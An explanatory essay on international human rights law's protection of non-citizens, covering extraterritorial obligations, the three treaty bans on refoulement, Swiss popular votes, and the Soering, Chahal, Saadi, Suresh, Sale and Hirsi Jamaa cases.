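# Human rights duties to non-members: extraterritorial obligations, non-refoulement and the torture ban as limits on what a democracy, and an AI acting for it, may do

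## How human rights law protects people who are not members of a state

International human rights law consists of treaties and customary rules that limit what a state may do to people. Most of these limits protect people whatever their nationality. Some also cover what a state does to people outside its borders, and lawyers call these duties extraterritorial obligations. The duty that matters most to foreigners is non-refoulement (from the French *refouler*, to drive back), the ban on sending people to a place where they face persecution, torture or similar serious harm. These rules raise a particular problem for a democracy, which is a political community that decides for itself, because many of its decisions affect non-members, people who are not its citizens and cannot vote on them.

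In Switzerland, for example, citizens vote directly on constitutional amendments. On 28 November 2010, 53 per cent of voters approved the automatic expulsion of foreign nationals who commit certain crimes, including benefit fraud. Moeckli's *Of Minarets and Foreign Criminals* (2011) recounts that, before the vote, the government had warned that the provision would conflict with the right to private and family life. A little over 5 million of the country's 7.8 million people could vote. The people threatened with expulsion could not, though some of their Swiss relatives could. The result fits an earlier pattern. Moeckli reports a study by Adrian Vatter and Deniz Danaci of all 193 Swiss federal and cantonal votes between 1960 and 2007 that touched the interests of minorities. It found that disabled and homosexual people did as well in popular votes as in parliament, but foreign nationals did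 markedly worse.

Another Swiss proposal never reached the voters. In 1990 the Swiss Democrats, a nationalist party, launched an asylum initiative that would have forced the country to give up non-refoulement. Bürgisser (2025), in *Outwardly open, inwardly closed*, describes how the justice minister, Arnold Koller, advised against holding a vote, arguing that Switzerland would otherwise "cease to be a state based on the rule of law". The government asked Parliament to declare the initiative invalid, the first time it had done so because of a conflict with international law, and Parliament agreed in March 1996. A rival initiative against illegal immigration was also harsh, but according to the Swiss Federal Council it still allowed an appeal to examine whether removal would expose an asylum seeker to persecution or torture. *Hoher Jastimmenanteil bei der ersten «SVP-Asylinitiative»* (Dubach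 2010) records that voters rejected it on 1 December 1996.

Switzerland's present constitution makes the same distinction. Parliament must strike down an initiative that conflicts with peremptory norms of international law. Moeckli says the authorities interpret these norms narrowly, as covering the bans on genocide, slavery and torture, non-refoulement, the core of the laws of war, and the treaty guarantees that no emergency can suspend. Family life is not on the list, so a majority could vote on it. The listed rules work as membership-independent constraints, meaning that they limit what a state may do to a person whether or not that person belongs to the polity.

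### Who holds the rights

Three treaties provide most of this protection. The oldest is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces. Article 1 requires states to secure the Convention's rights to "everyone within their jurisdiction", regardless of nationality. "Jurisdiction" here means the relation between a state and a person that must exist before the state owes that person duties under a human rights treaty. This is different from a court's power to try a case or a parliament's power to legislate.

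The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which is open to states worldwide, obliges a state under Article 2(1) to respect and ensure the Covenant's rights "to all individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The Covenant's scope is disputed because of the word "and". In 1995 the US State Department's Legal Adviser, Conrad Harper, told the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that supervises the Covenant, that a person must meet both conditions. He cited the drafting history, saying that delegates had voted to add "within its territory" to limit the duty.

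Harold Koh, who held the same office fifteen years later, rejected that view in the US State Department's *Memorandum Opinion on the Geographic Scope of the International Covenant* (2010). He found two ambiguities in the sentence. The word "and" may join two conditions or list two groups of people, and the phrase about territory may limit both "respect" and "ensure" or only "ensure". Koh also pointed out that, on Harper's reading, the Covenant would not prohibit a state from torturing a prisoner in its complete control, so long as it did so abroad.

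Koh's own solution gave the duties to respect and to ensure rights different scopes. A state must *respect* the rights wherever it exercises authority or effective control over the person or the situation, which means that it and its agents must not violate them. It must *ensure* them only inside its territory, by legislating or otherwise protecting people from third parties. The reason is practical, because a government that tried to protect people in another country would come into conflict with that country's own government. It can refrain from torture there without interfering with anyone. Koh's memorandum recommended a change in the American position but did not itself make one.

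The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 31* (2004) goes further than Koh. It extends both duties to anyone within a state's "power or effective control", even outside its territory, and includes asylum seekers, refugees and migrant workers among the people who hold the rights. General comments carry authority but do not bind states, so the disagreement remains unresolved. It matters less for torture than for most other subjects, because Koh and the Committee agree that a state may not torture the people it holds abroad.

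The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) defines torture in Article 1 as the intentional infliction of severe physical or mental pain or suffering for a purpose such as extracting information, punishing or intimidating, or for a discriminatory reason. The definition applies only where a public official inflicts, instigates, consents to or acquiesces in the act, and it excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions. Each state must prevent torture "in any territory under its jurisdiction", which the UN Committee against Torture takes to cover every area where the state has effective control in law or in fact. Each state must also make torture a crime and either extradite a suspect found on its soil or submit the case for prosecution. Interrogators can therefore be prosecuted themselves, and an order from a superior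 is no defence.

The bodies that supervise these treaties recognise two main ways that people outside a state's borders can come within its jurisdiction. The first is control of territory. A state that runs a foreign area, lawfully or not, owes duties to the people who live there. The second is control of a person, as when soldiers or police hold somebody in custody. General Comment 31 applies this second basis to troops abroad, including peacekeepers, regardless of how they obtained their power. Both bases fit occupation and detention well, but they fit less well when a state kills from a distance or reads a foreigner's messages without controlling the person or the place, and courts have disagreed about such cases.

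### Three bans on return

Non-refoulement has three main treaty sources, and they differ in whom they protect, from what, and how firmly. The 1951 Refugee Convention, reprinted in UNHCR's *Convention and Protocol Relating to the Status of Refugees*, contains the classic version. (UNHCR is the UN refugee agency.)

| | Refugee Convention, Article 33 | Convention against Torture, Article 3 | European Convention, Article 3 |
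|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Refugees: people outside their country with a well-founded fear of persecution. Also asylum seekers, until a final decision on their claim. War criminals and some other serious offenders fall outside it. | Any person | Any person within the state's jurisdiction |
| From what harm | A threat to life or freedom because of race, religion, nationality, social group or political opinion | Torture in which an official takes part or acquiesces | Torture, and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment |
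| Exceptions | A refugee whom the state has reasonable grounds to regard as a danger to its security, or who has a final conviction for a particularly serious crime and endangers the community | None | None |
| Who supervises it | UNHCR, which has no power to rule on complaints. States may take disputes with each other to the International Court of Justice. | The Committee against Torture, ten independent experts. It reviews reports from states and hears individuals only where the state has accepted that procedure. | The European Court of Human Rights, in judgments that bind the state concerned |

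Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment but doesn't mention removal. Since 1989, the European Court has held that a state breaches the article if it sends someone to a place where they face a real risk of such treatment. The Human Rights Committee has drawn a similar ban from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In each case, the decision-maker must assess a future risk. Under the Convention against Torture, the test is whether there are "substantial grounds for believing" that the person would be in danger of torture, so the person need not prove that it will happen. Officials must consider, among other things, whether the receiving country has a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations.

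The differences between these rules become clear when the person is dangerous. A refugee with a final conviction for murder, whom the host state has good reason to think will kill again, can no longer rely on Article 33 of the Refugee Convention. Article 3 of the Convention against Torture still forbids his removal if the police at home would torture him. If he would face inhuman treatment that falls short of torture, that article does not protect him, but Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights does. Both bans are absolute, but they cover fewer kinds of harm than Article 33. Neither clearly protects him if he would be imprisoned in tolerable conditions for his political opinions, though this can be persecution, which Article 33 would otherwise have covered.

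In its 2007 *Advisory Opinion on the Extraterritorial Application of Non-Refoulement Obligations*, UNHCR holds that a state breaches its duty if it sends a person to a second state and ignores the risk that the second state will send him or her on to the place of danger, a practice known as chain refoulement. General Comment 31 likewise covers any country to which the person may later go. A government therefore has to consider what the second state will do next, even if that state is itself safe. UNHCR adds that the duty binds every organ of the state and any other person or entity acting on its behalf, even one that exceeds its instructions, so a government cannot avoid the duty by hiring someone else to carry out the removal.

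Enforcement of these protections varies much more than their wording. Only the European Court of Human Rights can bind a state at the request of a person facing removal. The UN Committee against Torture notes that most of the complaints it receives concern Article 3 of the Convention against Torture, which suggests that people facing removal complain to the Committee where they can.

### Absolute rights, derogation and peremptory norms

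A state may restrict most human rights if it can show, in the words of the UN Human Rights Committee, that its measures are necessary and "proportionate to the pursuance of legitimate aims". The right to family life is one of these. A court can weigh a foreigner's marriage and children against the gravity of his crime, and either may outweigh the other. *Automatic* expulsion was such an awkward proposal because it removed this weighing. An absolute right is one that no public interest can outweigh, and the standard example is the right not to be tortured. Under Article 2 of the Convention against Torture, neither war, the threat of war nor any other public emergency can justify torture.

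Derogation is the formal suspension of some treaty rights during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Both the Covenant and the European Convention allow it, but neither allows states to suspend the ban on torture. A right that cannot be suspended is not necessarily absolute. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019) states that no emergency permits derogation from the right to life, yet the Covenant forbids only *arbitrary* killing, and some killings in war and policing are lawful. UNHCR also describes Article 33 of the Refugee Convention as non-derogable, although the article has exceptions.

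A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, takes precedence over treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines it as a norm that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no derogation, which here means that states cannot agree to set it aside. Two governments could not, for example, make torture lawful by signing a treaty. A state can leave either the Refugee Convention or the Convention against Torture on one year's notice, but this ends only its duties under that treaty, and the state remains bound by any peremptory norm.

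It is less certain than the Swiss list implies how much of non-refoulement has peremptory rank. UNHCR says the ban on torture has it, and so does the rule against returning anyone to torture, as an inherent part of that ban. It says the rule against returning refugees to persecution is customary law, which also binds states outside the treaties, and cites a 1982 statement by its governing committee that this rule was "progressively acquiring" peremptory character. It described the rule against return to cruel or degrading treatment short of torture only as a custom in the making. UNHCR has a mandate to promote refugee protection, so one would expect it to read the law generously, which makes its caution on the last point more telling.

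### What the rules leave open

The bans on return are duties not to harm, not duties to admit. UNHCR accepts that Article 33 gives nobody a right to asylum in a particular state. A government that does not want to grant asylum may send the person to a safe third country or offer temporary refuge, but it may not take any course that sends the person, directly or indirectly, to the place of danger. In practice, though, the bans can require a state to let people in. A government cannot know whether removal is safe without examining the case, so UNHCR concludes that states will generally have to admit people for long enough to hear their claims. If no safe country will take the person, the duty not to return them requires the government to let them stay.

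The Refugee Convention prescribes no asylum procedure, which leaves a majority some room to decide how claims are handled. Dawn's *Swiss vote for strict asylum rules* (2006) reported that 68 per cent of Swiss voters backed tighter asylum rules in September 2006. Human Rights Watch (2006) had objected that the new law would exclude people who arrived without valid papers from the asylum procedure. A state can keep the ban on return in law and still fail to identify the people the ban protects if officials never ask them what they fear.

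A more recent initiative by the Swiss People's Party goes further. It would cap grants of asylum at 5,000 a year and abolish provisional admission, according to *Swiss Refugee Council opposed to the initiative aimed at restricting rights*, a summary by the EU's asylum agency, EUAA. The Refugee Council, a Swiss non-governmental organisation, argues that the initiative would breach non-refoulement. The cap alone is the easier part to defend, because international law does not oblige Switzerland to grant asylum to the 5,001st refugee. But it does oblige Switzerland not to send that refugee back to persecution, and the cap would soon conflict with that duty if the refugee had no other permission to stay.

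Foreigners also gain no say in the decision. The UN Human Rights Committee notes that some Covenant rights belong only to citizens, and the main one is political participation under Article 25, which includes the vote. Article 13 applies specifically to aliens and gives those lawfully present certain procedural protections against expulsion. These treaties do not require a parliament to weigh foreigners' interests equally with citizens' when it sets visa rules, tariffs or an aid budget. It may give foreigners' interests little or no weight, provided that it does nothing the treaties specifically forbid.

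## Returning a person to torture: Soering and Chahal

The European Court of Human Rights first read a ban on removal into Article 3 of the Convention in the *Soering case* (1989). The case began in March 1985, when somebody stabbed William and Nancy Haysom to death at their home in Bedford County, Virginia. Their daughter Elizabeth and her German boyfriend, Jens Soering, then 18, were students at the University of Virginia. Elizabeth and Soering disappeared that October, and police in England arrested them the following April for cheque fraud. Soering told a Virginia investigator that he had killed the Haysoms because they opposed the relationship. He later withdrew the confession and has maintained his innocence. A grand jury charged him with capital murder, and in August 1986 the United States asked Britain to hand him over.

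Britain had abolished the death penalty for murder. Its extradition treaty with the United States allowed it to refuse extradition unless it received a satisfactory assurance that no death sentence would be carried out. The county prosecutor, James Updike, promised only that the sentencing judge would hear that Britain did not want Soering executed, and he intended to ask for the death penalty himself. Germany, which has no death penalty, also wanted to try Soering, but British prosecutors advised that its evidence was too weak to support extradition under English law. The Home Secretary signed the warrant for Soering's surrender to the United States in August 1988.

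The Convention expressly permitted capital punishment, so Soering's lawyers complained about the wait for execution. Virginia had executed seven people since 1977, on average six to eight years after trial. Most condemned prisoners lived at Mecklenburg Correctional Center in cells of 3 by 2.2 metres, and wore handcuffs and waist shackles when they moved around the prison. Fifteen days before an execution, guards moved the prisoner to an unlit cell near the electric chair, kept the lights outside the cell always on, and watched him around the clock. A prisoner who kept appealing might go there several times. Soering also feared rape and assault, but Britain disputed his evidence, and the Court relied only on facts Britain accepted.

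All eighteen judges held that extradition would breach Article 3. They cited the length of the wait, the conditions, Soering's youth and the psychiatric evidence that his mental state had impaired his responsibility. They also noted that a trial in Germany would bring him to justice without that suffering. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints before they reached the Court, had earlier found no breach of Article 3 by six votes to five. De Meyer (1989), in *Concurring Opinion of Judge De Meyer*, wanted to go further than his colleagues and thought the main issue was that extradition would put Soering's life in jeopardy.

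Britain then told the United States that it would surrender Soering only on charges that did not carry the death penalty, and the United States accepted. He flew to Virginia in January 1990. A jury convicted him of both murders that June, and he received two life sentences. Virginia paroled him in November 2019, and the United States deported him to Germany the next month.

### Why the sending state is responsible

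Nobody suggested that British officials would mistreat Soering. Britain argued that it would be "straining the language" of Article 3 to say that a state had "subjected" a man to whatever another state later did to him. It added that European judges would in effect be judging a country that had never signed the Convention. Britain also argued that if Article 3 applied at all, it should apply only where ill-treatment was certain, imminent and serious.

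The European Court of Human Rights conceded a good deal of this. The Convention did not govern Virginia, and states did not have to make sure that every country to which they extradited people met all its standards. But the Court held that a state was still answerable for its own decision to send someone into such treatment. In numbered steps, its reasoning runs as follows:

1. Article 3 forbids a state to subject anyone within its jurisdiction to torture or to inhuman or degrading treatment, without exception.
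2. A prisoner whom a state is holding for extradition is within its jurisdiction.
3. Handing him over is the state's own act.
4. If there are substantial grounds for believing that he faces a real risk of such treatment in the receiving country, his exposure to that risk is a direct and foreseeable consequence of the handover.
5. A state that knowingly exposes a person to such a risk breaches Article 3, even though foreign officials would do the harm.
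6. A state therefore breaches Article 3 if it hands him over in those circumstances.

The Court treated removal as the removing state's own act by placing the breach at the handover. Britain would have done wrong by exposing Soering to the risk, and it would have done so as soon as he left, even if a jury had later acquitted him. The Court made no finding about American responsibility, and it praised Virginia's courts. Its reasoning answers the objection that Britain would only have given others the opportunity to mistreat Soering, since a prosecutor, jury, judge or governor could still have spared him a cell at Mecklenburg.

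A harder objection is that a deported foreigner often returns to the country where he would have been living anyway, so removing him might seem like ending a favour, which is closer to declining to help than to causing harm. But officials carry out the deportation by detaining him, taking him to an airport and putting him on a plane. Italy puts a dissident in danger if it arrests him in Milan and flies him to Tunis, whereas refusing him a visa while he is in a Tunisian prison leaves him in no more danger than before. The distinction is less clear at a border fence, where a guard uses force against someone who has not yet got in, but the premise seems sound for a prisoner in custody.

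The fifth step, that exposing someone to a risk of torture breaches the same rule as torturing him, is much more open to dispute. The wording of Article 3 does not settle it, and the Court relied on the Convention's purpose. It thought that knowingly surrendering someone to torture was incompatible with the Convention's values, "however heinous the crime allegedly committed", and then extended the rule to inhuman and degrading treatment. Britain had pointed out that other treaties, including the UN Convention against Torture, explicitly banned return, which might suggest that a treaty without an explicit ban did not prohibit it. The Court replied that the duty not to return someone could be inherent in the general ban. That reply depends on a judgment about the ban's purpose, which a government could reject while accepting that removal was its own act.

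The judges also wrote that, in deciding what counted as inhuman treatment in extradition cases, they had to consider the public interest in bringing fugitives to justice, and they referred to a "fair balance" between the community and the individual. This passage gave governments an argument that Britain used seven years later.

### Chahal and the danger to the public

Karamjit Singh Chahal, an Indian Sikh, entered Britain illegally in 1971 and received permission to stay indefinitely in 1974 under an amnesty. The European Court of Human Rights' *Chahal v. The United Kingdom* (1996) records that he visited Punjab in 1984, during a violent conflict over an independent Sikh state. By his account, the Punjab police held him for 21 days, beat him unconscious, gave him electric shocks and staged a mock execution. Back in Britain he became a leading figure in a Sikh separatist organisation. The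 Home Office alleged that he had supplied money and equipment to terrorists in Punjab and helped plan attacks in India and Britain. Police had arrested him over alleged plots to murder the Indian prime minister and moderate Sikhs in Britain, but released him each time without charge. An appeal court quashed his only convictions, for assault and affray.

In August 1990 the Home Secretary decided to deport Chahal on grounds of national security, and he was held in Bedford Prison. He had no right of appeal. An advisory panel heard his case, but he could not have a lawyer there, learn the sources of the allegations or see the panel's advice. He was still in prison when the European Court gave judgment more than six years later.

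Britain first argued that Article 3 contained an implied exception, which let a state deport a dangerous person even to a real risk of ill-treatment if national security required it. It cited the "fair balance" passage in *Soering* and the security exception in the Refugee Convention. Failing that, it argued that the threat a person posed should at least be one factor in the decision. The stronger the evidence of future ill-treatment, the less the threat would count, but if the risk was seriously in doubt, the threat could decide the matter.

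The European Court of Human Rights held, by twelve votes to seven, that deporting Chahal to India would breach Article 3. The majority said the ban was "equally absolute in expulsion cases", so a person's activities, "however undesirable or dangerous, cannot be a material consideration". They rejected Britain's reading of *Soering* and its appeal to the Refugee Convention. Because they had ruled the danger irrelevant, they did not examine whether the allegations against Chahal were true.

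The seven dissenters, among them the British judge, Sir John Freeland, accepted that no security interest could justify ill-treatment by a state within its own jurisdiction. But they thought the article applied only indirectly to removal, so a government could weigh the threat at home against the extent of the risk abroad. This directly challenged the fifth step of the *Soering* argument. The majority asserted that the ban was just as absolute when a state removed somebody, but gave little reason why a possible harm by others should count the same as a certain harm by the state's own officials.

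The judgment also changed British procedure. English courts had asked only whether the Home Secretary had balanced the two dangers. The European judges unanimously found that this gave Chahal no effective remedy, and they required an independent examination of the risk to him, regardless of what he might have done. Britain released Chahal, and in 1997 Parliament created the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, where security-cleared lawyers can challenge secret evidence on behalf of a person who may not see it. The European Court had pointed to a similar procedure in Canada.

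### The real risk test, applied to Chahal

With the security case set aside, the outcome depended on whether Chahal could show that he would face a real risk of treatment contrary to Article 3 if Britain sent him to India. India's poor human rights record and his torture by the Punjab police in 1984 were relevant, but they weren't enough to prove this. Britain had offered to fly him to any international airport in India that he chose, so the judges had to consider the danger to a well-known Sikh separatist anywhere in the country, not only in Punjab.

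The date mattered because violence in Punjab had peaked in 1992 and then declined. Chahal's lawyers wanted the European Court of Human Rights to assess the risk as of June 1992, when the decision to deport him became final. Otherwise, they argued, a government could use the delay to improve its case. The Court sided with Britain on this point. Because Chahal was still in the country, it assessed the risk at the time of its examination in 1996. If Britain had already deported him, the Court would have looked mainly at what Britain knew, or ought to have known, when he left.

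An applicant normally has to produce the evidence for such a risk, and the government then has to dispel any doubts it raises. The Court can also obtain material beyond what the two sides file. In Chahal's case, much of the evidence came from official bodies with no obvious reason to help him. India's National Human Rights Commission had given the impression that the Punjab police were beyond lawful control. The UN's expert on torture had called torture in Indian police custody "endemic". Amnesty International reported that Punjab officers had killed suspects in other Indian states, and similar claims appeared in a US State Department report and a decision by a British immigration tribunal. Britain objected that nobody could verify Amnesty's cases, but the judges gave them weight because other sources supported them.

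Britain had good evidence of improvement in Punjab. Deaths from terrorism had fallen sharply, elections had resumed and courts had ruled against some police officers. The majority accepted all this but found no sign of fundamental reform in the Punjab police. Its chief had presided over some of the worst abuses, and when he retired his deputy replaced him.

Britain also thought that Chahal's fame would make him safer, because India would take care to protect a man whom the world was watching. The majority thought that it would make him a target for hard-liners in the security forces, especially since Britain had publicly called him a terrorist. India had promised, in a letter that the European Court of Human Rights quotes, that he would "enjoy the same legal protection as any other Indian citizen". The judges gave this promise little weight because they doubted that India could control its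 police, though they did not doubt its good faith.

The "substantial grounds" standard requires more than a bare possibility of ill-treatment, but the applicant need not show that ill-treatment is more likely than not. Judges who accept this test can still disagree about how it applies. The dissenters read the same reports as the majority and accepted that there was some risk, but argued that publicity was at least as likely to protect Chahal as to endanger him. They would have found no breach even on the majority's view of the law.

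### Saadi and the case for balancing

After the attacks of September 2001, several governments tried to reopen the question. They got their chance in *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights case of Nassim Saadi, a Tunisian living in Milan. Italian police arrested him in October 2002 on suspicion of international terrorism. In May 2005 a Milan court found that charge unproven but convicted him of criminal conspiracy, forgery and receiving stolen goods, and sentenced him to four and a half years. Two days later a military court in Tunis sentenced him in his absence to twenty years for belonging to a terrorist organisation abroad.

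Italy released him on 4 August 2006, and four days later the interior minister ordered his deportation to Tunisia under a new anti-terrorism law. Saadi asked for asylum, saying he feared torture. The Milan police chief declared the request inadmissible because Saadi was a danger to national security. When Saadi produced reports on Tunisia by Amnesty International and the US State Department, the police said they could not consider the reports because they had already refused his request. The European Court asked Italy to suspend the deportation while it examined the case.

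Britain intervened in support of Italy. According to *Saadi v Italy*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, the two governments claimed that international terrorism had called the existing case law into question. A concurring opinion reproduced by the legal database Lexploria records that Lithuania, Portugal and Slovakia joined Britain in intervening in parallel cases against the Netherlands.

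Their case was serious. The right to life obliges a government to take reasonable steps to protect the people a terrorist might kill. Intelligence that convinces a minister may be unusable in a criminal trial because it would expose an informant or falls short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The state cannot simply lock the person up instead. Under the Convention it may detain a foreigner for deportation only while it is actively pursuing his removal, and in 2004 Britain's highest court had condemned the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects. The absolute rule can therefore require a government to let someone it sincerely believes to be dangerous live among the people he may attack. The rule requires this to prevent a harm that might never occur, and that the government does not want and would not itself inflict.

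Britain proposed two changes. The Court could relax the rule when the harm would come from another state rather than one bound by the Convention, and allow the risk of that harm to be "weighed against the interests of the community as a whole", as Crimes of War (2008) reports the argument. Or it could keep the rule but raise the standard of proof, so that a person who threatened national security would have to show that ill-treatment was more likely than not.

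All seventeen judges, this time including the British judge, Nicolas Bratza, rejected both proposals. The International Commission of Jurists' *European Court of Human Rights reaffirms the absolute prohibition on return to torture* welcomed the ruling as confirmation that not even terrorism could justify such a removal. The Court's central point was that the danger a person poses is a separate question from the risk he faces on return. The evidence either shows a substantial risk of ill-treatment or it does not, and the threat a man poses in Italy does not reduce the risk he faces in Tunisia.

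This is a convincing answer to Britain's proposal for a higher standard of proof. If anything, evidence that a person is dangerous suggests a greater risk of torture. Chahal was in more danger in India because Britain had called him a terrorist, and Saadi was in more danger in Tunisia because a Tunisian court had convicted him of terrorism. Britain's proposal would have required the strongest proof from the people whom foreign security services were most likely to torture.

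This is a weaker answer to the proposal to balance the risk of torture against the threat a person poses. Someone who favours balancing can agree that the threat doesn't make torture less likely, and still argue that it may justify running the risk. To answer that, the Court had to rely on the ban being absolute. If Italy may not torture a suspect in Milan to prevent a bombing, it should not be able to gain the same safety by handing him to people who will. This reply is strong when torture is nearly certain and weaker as it becomes doubtful. The Court itself permits removal when the chance of torture is remote. In effect, it has set one compromise between safety and risk for everybody, at the threshold of "real risk", and it refuses to let governments set another for each individual.

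There are good practical reasons for that refusal. The official who would do the weighing is usually the one who wants the deportation, and his evidence may be secret or wrong. The allegations against Chahal had never been tested at trial. A court had found terrorism unproven in Saadi's case, yet the minister still called him a threat. The police chief's handling of the asylum request suggests how easily a finding of danger can stop officials from looking at the risk. The state can instead prosecute a suspect, keep him under surveillance or find a safe country that will take him. A Milan court had already forbidden Saadi to leave Italy and ordered him to report to the police three times a week. These measures cost more than deporting him to Tunisia and give less complete protection. Under the Court's rule, the state must accept both drawbacks.

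In June 2008, less than four months after the judgment, Italy deported another Tunisian, Essid Sami Ben Khemais, although the Court had asked it to wait. The Court found a breach of Article 3 the following year, when Ben Khemais was already in a Tunisian prison.

### Canada's exception

The Supreme Court of Canada had reached a different position in *Suresh v. Canada* (2002). Manickavasagam Suresh was a Tamil from Sri Lanka whom Canada had recognised as a refugee in 1991. The government later tried to deport him, alleging that he raised money for the Tamil Tigers, an armed movement then fighting for a separate Tamil state. The judges read international law much as the European Court did, and concluded that it rejects deportation to torture even when national security is at stake. But treaties do not override Canadian law directly, so the judges decided the case under section 7 of the Canadian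 Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which allows the state to take away a person's life, liberty or security only in accordance with "the principles of fundamental justice". The Court applied these principles by balancing competing interests.

The Canadian judges held that the balance would generally come down against deportation to torture. But they accepted that exceptional circumstances might justify it, and did not define those circumstances. Suresh won a new hearing because the minister had not given him a fair chance to answer the case against him. In most cases a Canadian judge and a European one would reach the same result, but a Canadian minister can still argue that the case before the court is exceptional.

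The UN bodies rejected the exception. In 2005 the Committee against Torture criticised the Supreme Court for failing to recognise that Article 3 of the Convention against Torture allows no exceptions. The Human Rights Committee had already dealt with the companion case of Mansour Ahani, an Iranian whom Canada accused of being a trained assassin. The Supreme Court had upheld his deportation on the same day that it decided *Suresh*, finding that he had not made a sufficient case that he faced torture. The Human Rights Committee asked Canada not to remove him while it considered his complaint, but Canada deported him to Iran in June 2002. Two years later the Committee found that Canada had breached the Covenant by denying him a fair procedure for assessing the risk, and added that nothing could be weighed against the ban on torture.

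## Stopping refugees at sea: Haiti and Libya

Soering, Chahal and Saadi were each already in the European state that wanted to remove them. A government with a navy can also stop a boat on the high seas, the waters beyond any state's territory, and send the passengers back before they arrive. American and European judges have reached opposite conclusions on whether the law allows this.

In September 1981 the United States and Haiti agreed that the US Coast Guard could stop boats carrying Haitians towards Florida. President Reagan's order to the Coast Guard barred it from returning refugees without their consent, so officials interviewed the passengers on board. According to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Sale v. Haitian Centers Council* (1993), the Coast Guard stopped about 25,000 Haitians over the next decade. It brought those with credible asylum claims to the United States to apply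 and sent the others home.

Soldiers overthrew Haiti's first democratically elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, on 30 September 1991. An American trial court found, and the government did not contest, that hundreds of Haitians had since suffered killing, torture, arbitrary detention or other violence because of their political beliefs. In the six months after October 1991, the Coast Guard picked up more than 34,000 people. The United States put many of them in a camp at its naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, which had room for about 12,500 and was full by May 1992. President George H. W. Bush could then bring Haitians to the United States for interviews or send them back without any. He chose to send them back, although a significant minority had been passing the interviews. President Clinton kept Bush's order, which applied only beyond American territorial waters and allowed the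 Attorney General to exempt refugees from return but did not require it.

Harold Koh argued the Haitians' case in the Supreme Court and lost by eight votes to one in June 1993, seventeen years before he wrote his memorandum on the scope of the Covenant.

### What "return" means

The Haitians relied on Article 33 of the Refugee Convention, which forbids states to "expel or return ('refouler')" refugees to danger. They also relied on an American statute that, in nearly the same words, forbade the Attorney General to "deport or return" them.

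Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, read the statute as applying only to hearings inside the United States. It named only the Attorney General, who conducted those hearings, and not the President or the Coast Guard. Courts also presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Congress makes clear that it does. Stevens did not accept Congress's 1980 deletion of the words "within the United States" from the provision as clear evidence of that. American law then distinguished between deporting people who had entered the country and excluding people who had not, even if they were physically present, and an old precedent had denied the second group protection. He thought Congress had deleted the phrase and added "or return" only to extend protection to that group.

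Stevens found the same distinction in the treaty. He read "expel" as referring to a refugee already admitted, and "return" to one stopped at the border. French dictionaries translated *refouler* as "repulse", "repel" or "drive back", which suggested to him resistance at a border "rather than an act of transporting someone to a particular destination". Someone on the high seas was neither inside the country nor at its border, so on his reading neither verb applied.

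Stevens also relied on the exception in Article 33 for a refugee who endangers the security of "the country in which he is". A refugee at sea is not in any country, so if the article applied there, the exception would not, and a dangerous man on a boat could claim protection that an equally dangerous man in Miami could not. Finally, Stevens cited the Swiss and Dutch delegates to the 1951 drafting conference, who had said they understood the article to cover only people who had already entered a country. He conceded that collecting refugees at sea and delivering them to the country they had fled "may even violate the spirit of Article 33", but he did not think the treaty's humanitarian purpose could bind states to an obligation they had not agreed to.

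In his dissent, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, Justice Harry Blackmun gave "return" its ordinary meaning. The article forbids return "in any manner whatsoever" and limits where a state may send a refugee, wherever it sends him from. He pointed out that *Le Monde* had used the verb *refouler* for this policy. The security exception mentions the refugee's location because only a refugee inside a country can endanger it by being there, so a state has no similar excuse for seizing people outside. The Dutch delegate had wanted to exclude mass migrations altogether. That would have freed states from the article at their land borders too, where even the majority accepted that it protected refugees.

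Blackmun's reading of the wording is stronger. The majority's strongest point is the evidence that some governments in 1951 wanted to avoid open-ended duties, but those governments were worried about having to let large groups in. Blackmun noted that the Haitians claimed no right of admission and did not deny that the United States could stop their boats. They objected to being taken back to Haiti. Stevens thought this distinction irrelevant, since the President could lawfully have blockaded Florida. But a blockade would have let the Haitians try to reach the Bahamas or Jamaica, whereas the Coast Guard took them to Port-au-Prince.

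The American government had once taken a view closer to Blackmun's. The Justice Department had advised that Article 33 imposed some procedural duties towards refugees outside the country, and Reagan's promise not to return refugees reflected that advice. The department later withdrew the advice.

Some of the Haitians' supporters had also complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. In March 1997 the Commission rejected the Supreme Court's reading and agreed with UNHCR that Article 33 had no geographical limit. It found that the United States had breached several rights in the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, including the rights to life, to personal security and to seek asylum. The Commission can only make recommendations, so American courts and the Coast Guard continued to apply *Sale*.

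### Hirsi Jamaa and the Italian ships

In May 2009 about 200 people left Libya for Italy in three boats. Italian vessels intercepted them in international waters south of Lampedusa. The Border Violence Monitoring Network's *Hirsi Jamaa and Others v Italy* recounts that the Italians took the passengers onto military ships, confiscated their belongings and handed the passengers over in Tripoli. Eleven Somalis and thirteen Eritreans from the group complained to the European Court of Human Rights.

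Italy argued that the operation was a rescue on the high seas and that it had exercised only minimal control over the passengers. The judges found that the passengers were within Italy's jurisdiction, even if the voyage was called a rescue. Migrants at Sea's *ECtHR Grand Chamber Italys maritime push back practice amounts to collective expulsion* (2012) reports two reasons for this finding. Italy had control in law because the ships flew its flag, and a ship on the high seas is subject to the exclusive authority of its flag state. Italy also had continuous control in fact, from boarding until the handover, because the crews were entirely Italian military personnel.

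The European Court of Human Rights' *Returning migrants to Libya without examining their case* (2012) announced a unanimous judgment. Italy had breached Article 3 twice, by exposing the passengers to ill-treatment in Libya and to the risk that Libya would send them on to Somalia or Eritrea. It had also denied them an effective remedy and breached the ban on collective expulsion, which forbids a state to remove a group of foreigners without considering each person's case.

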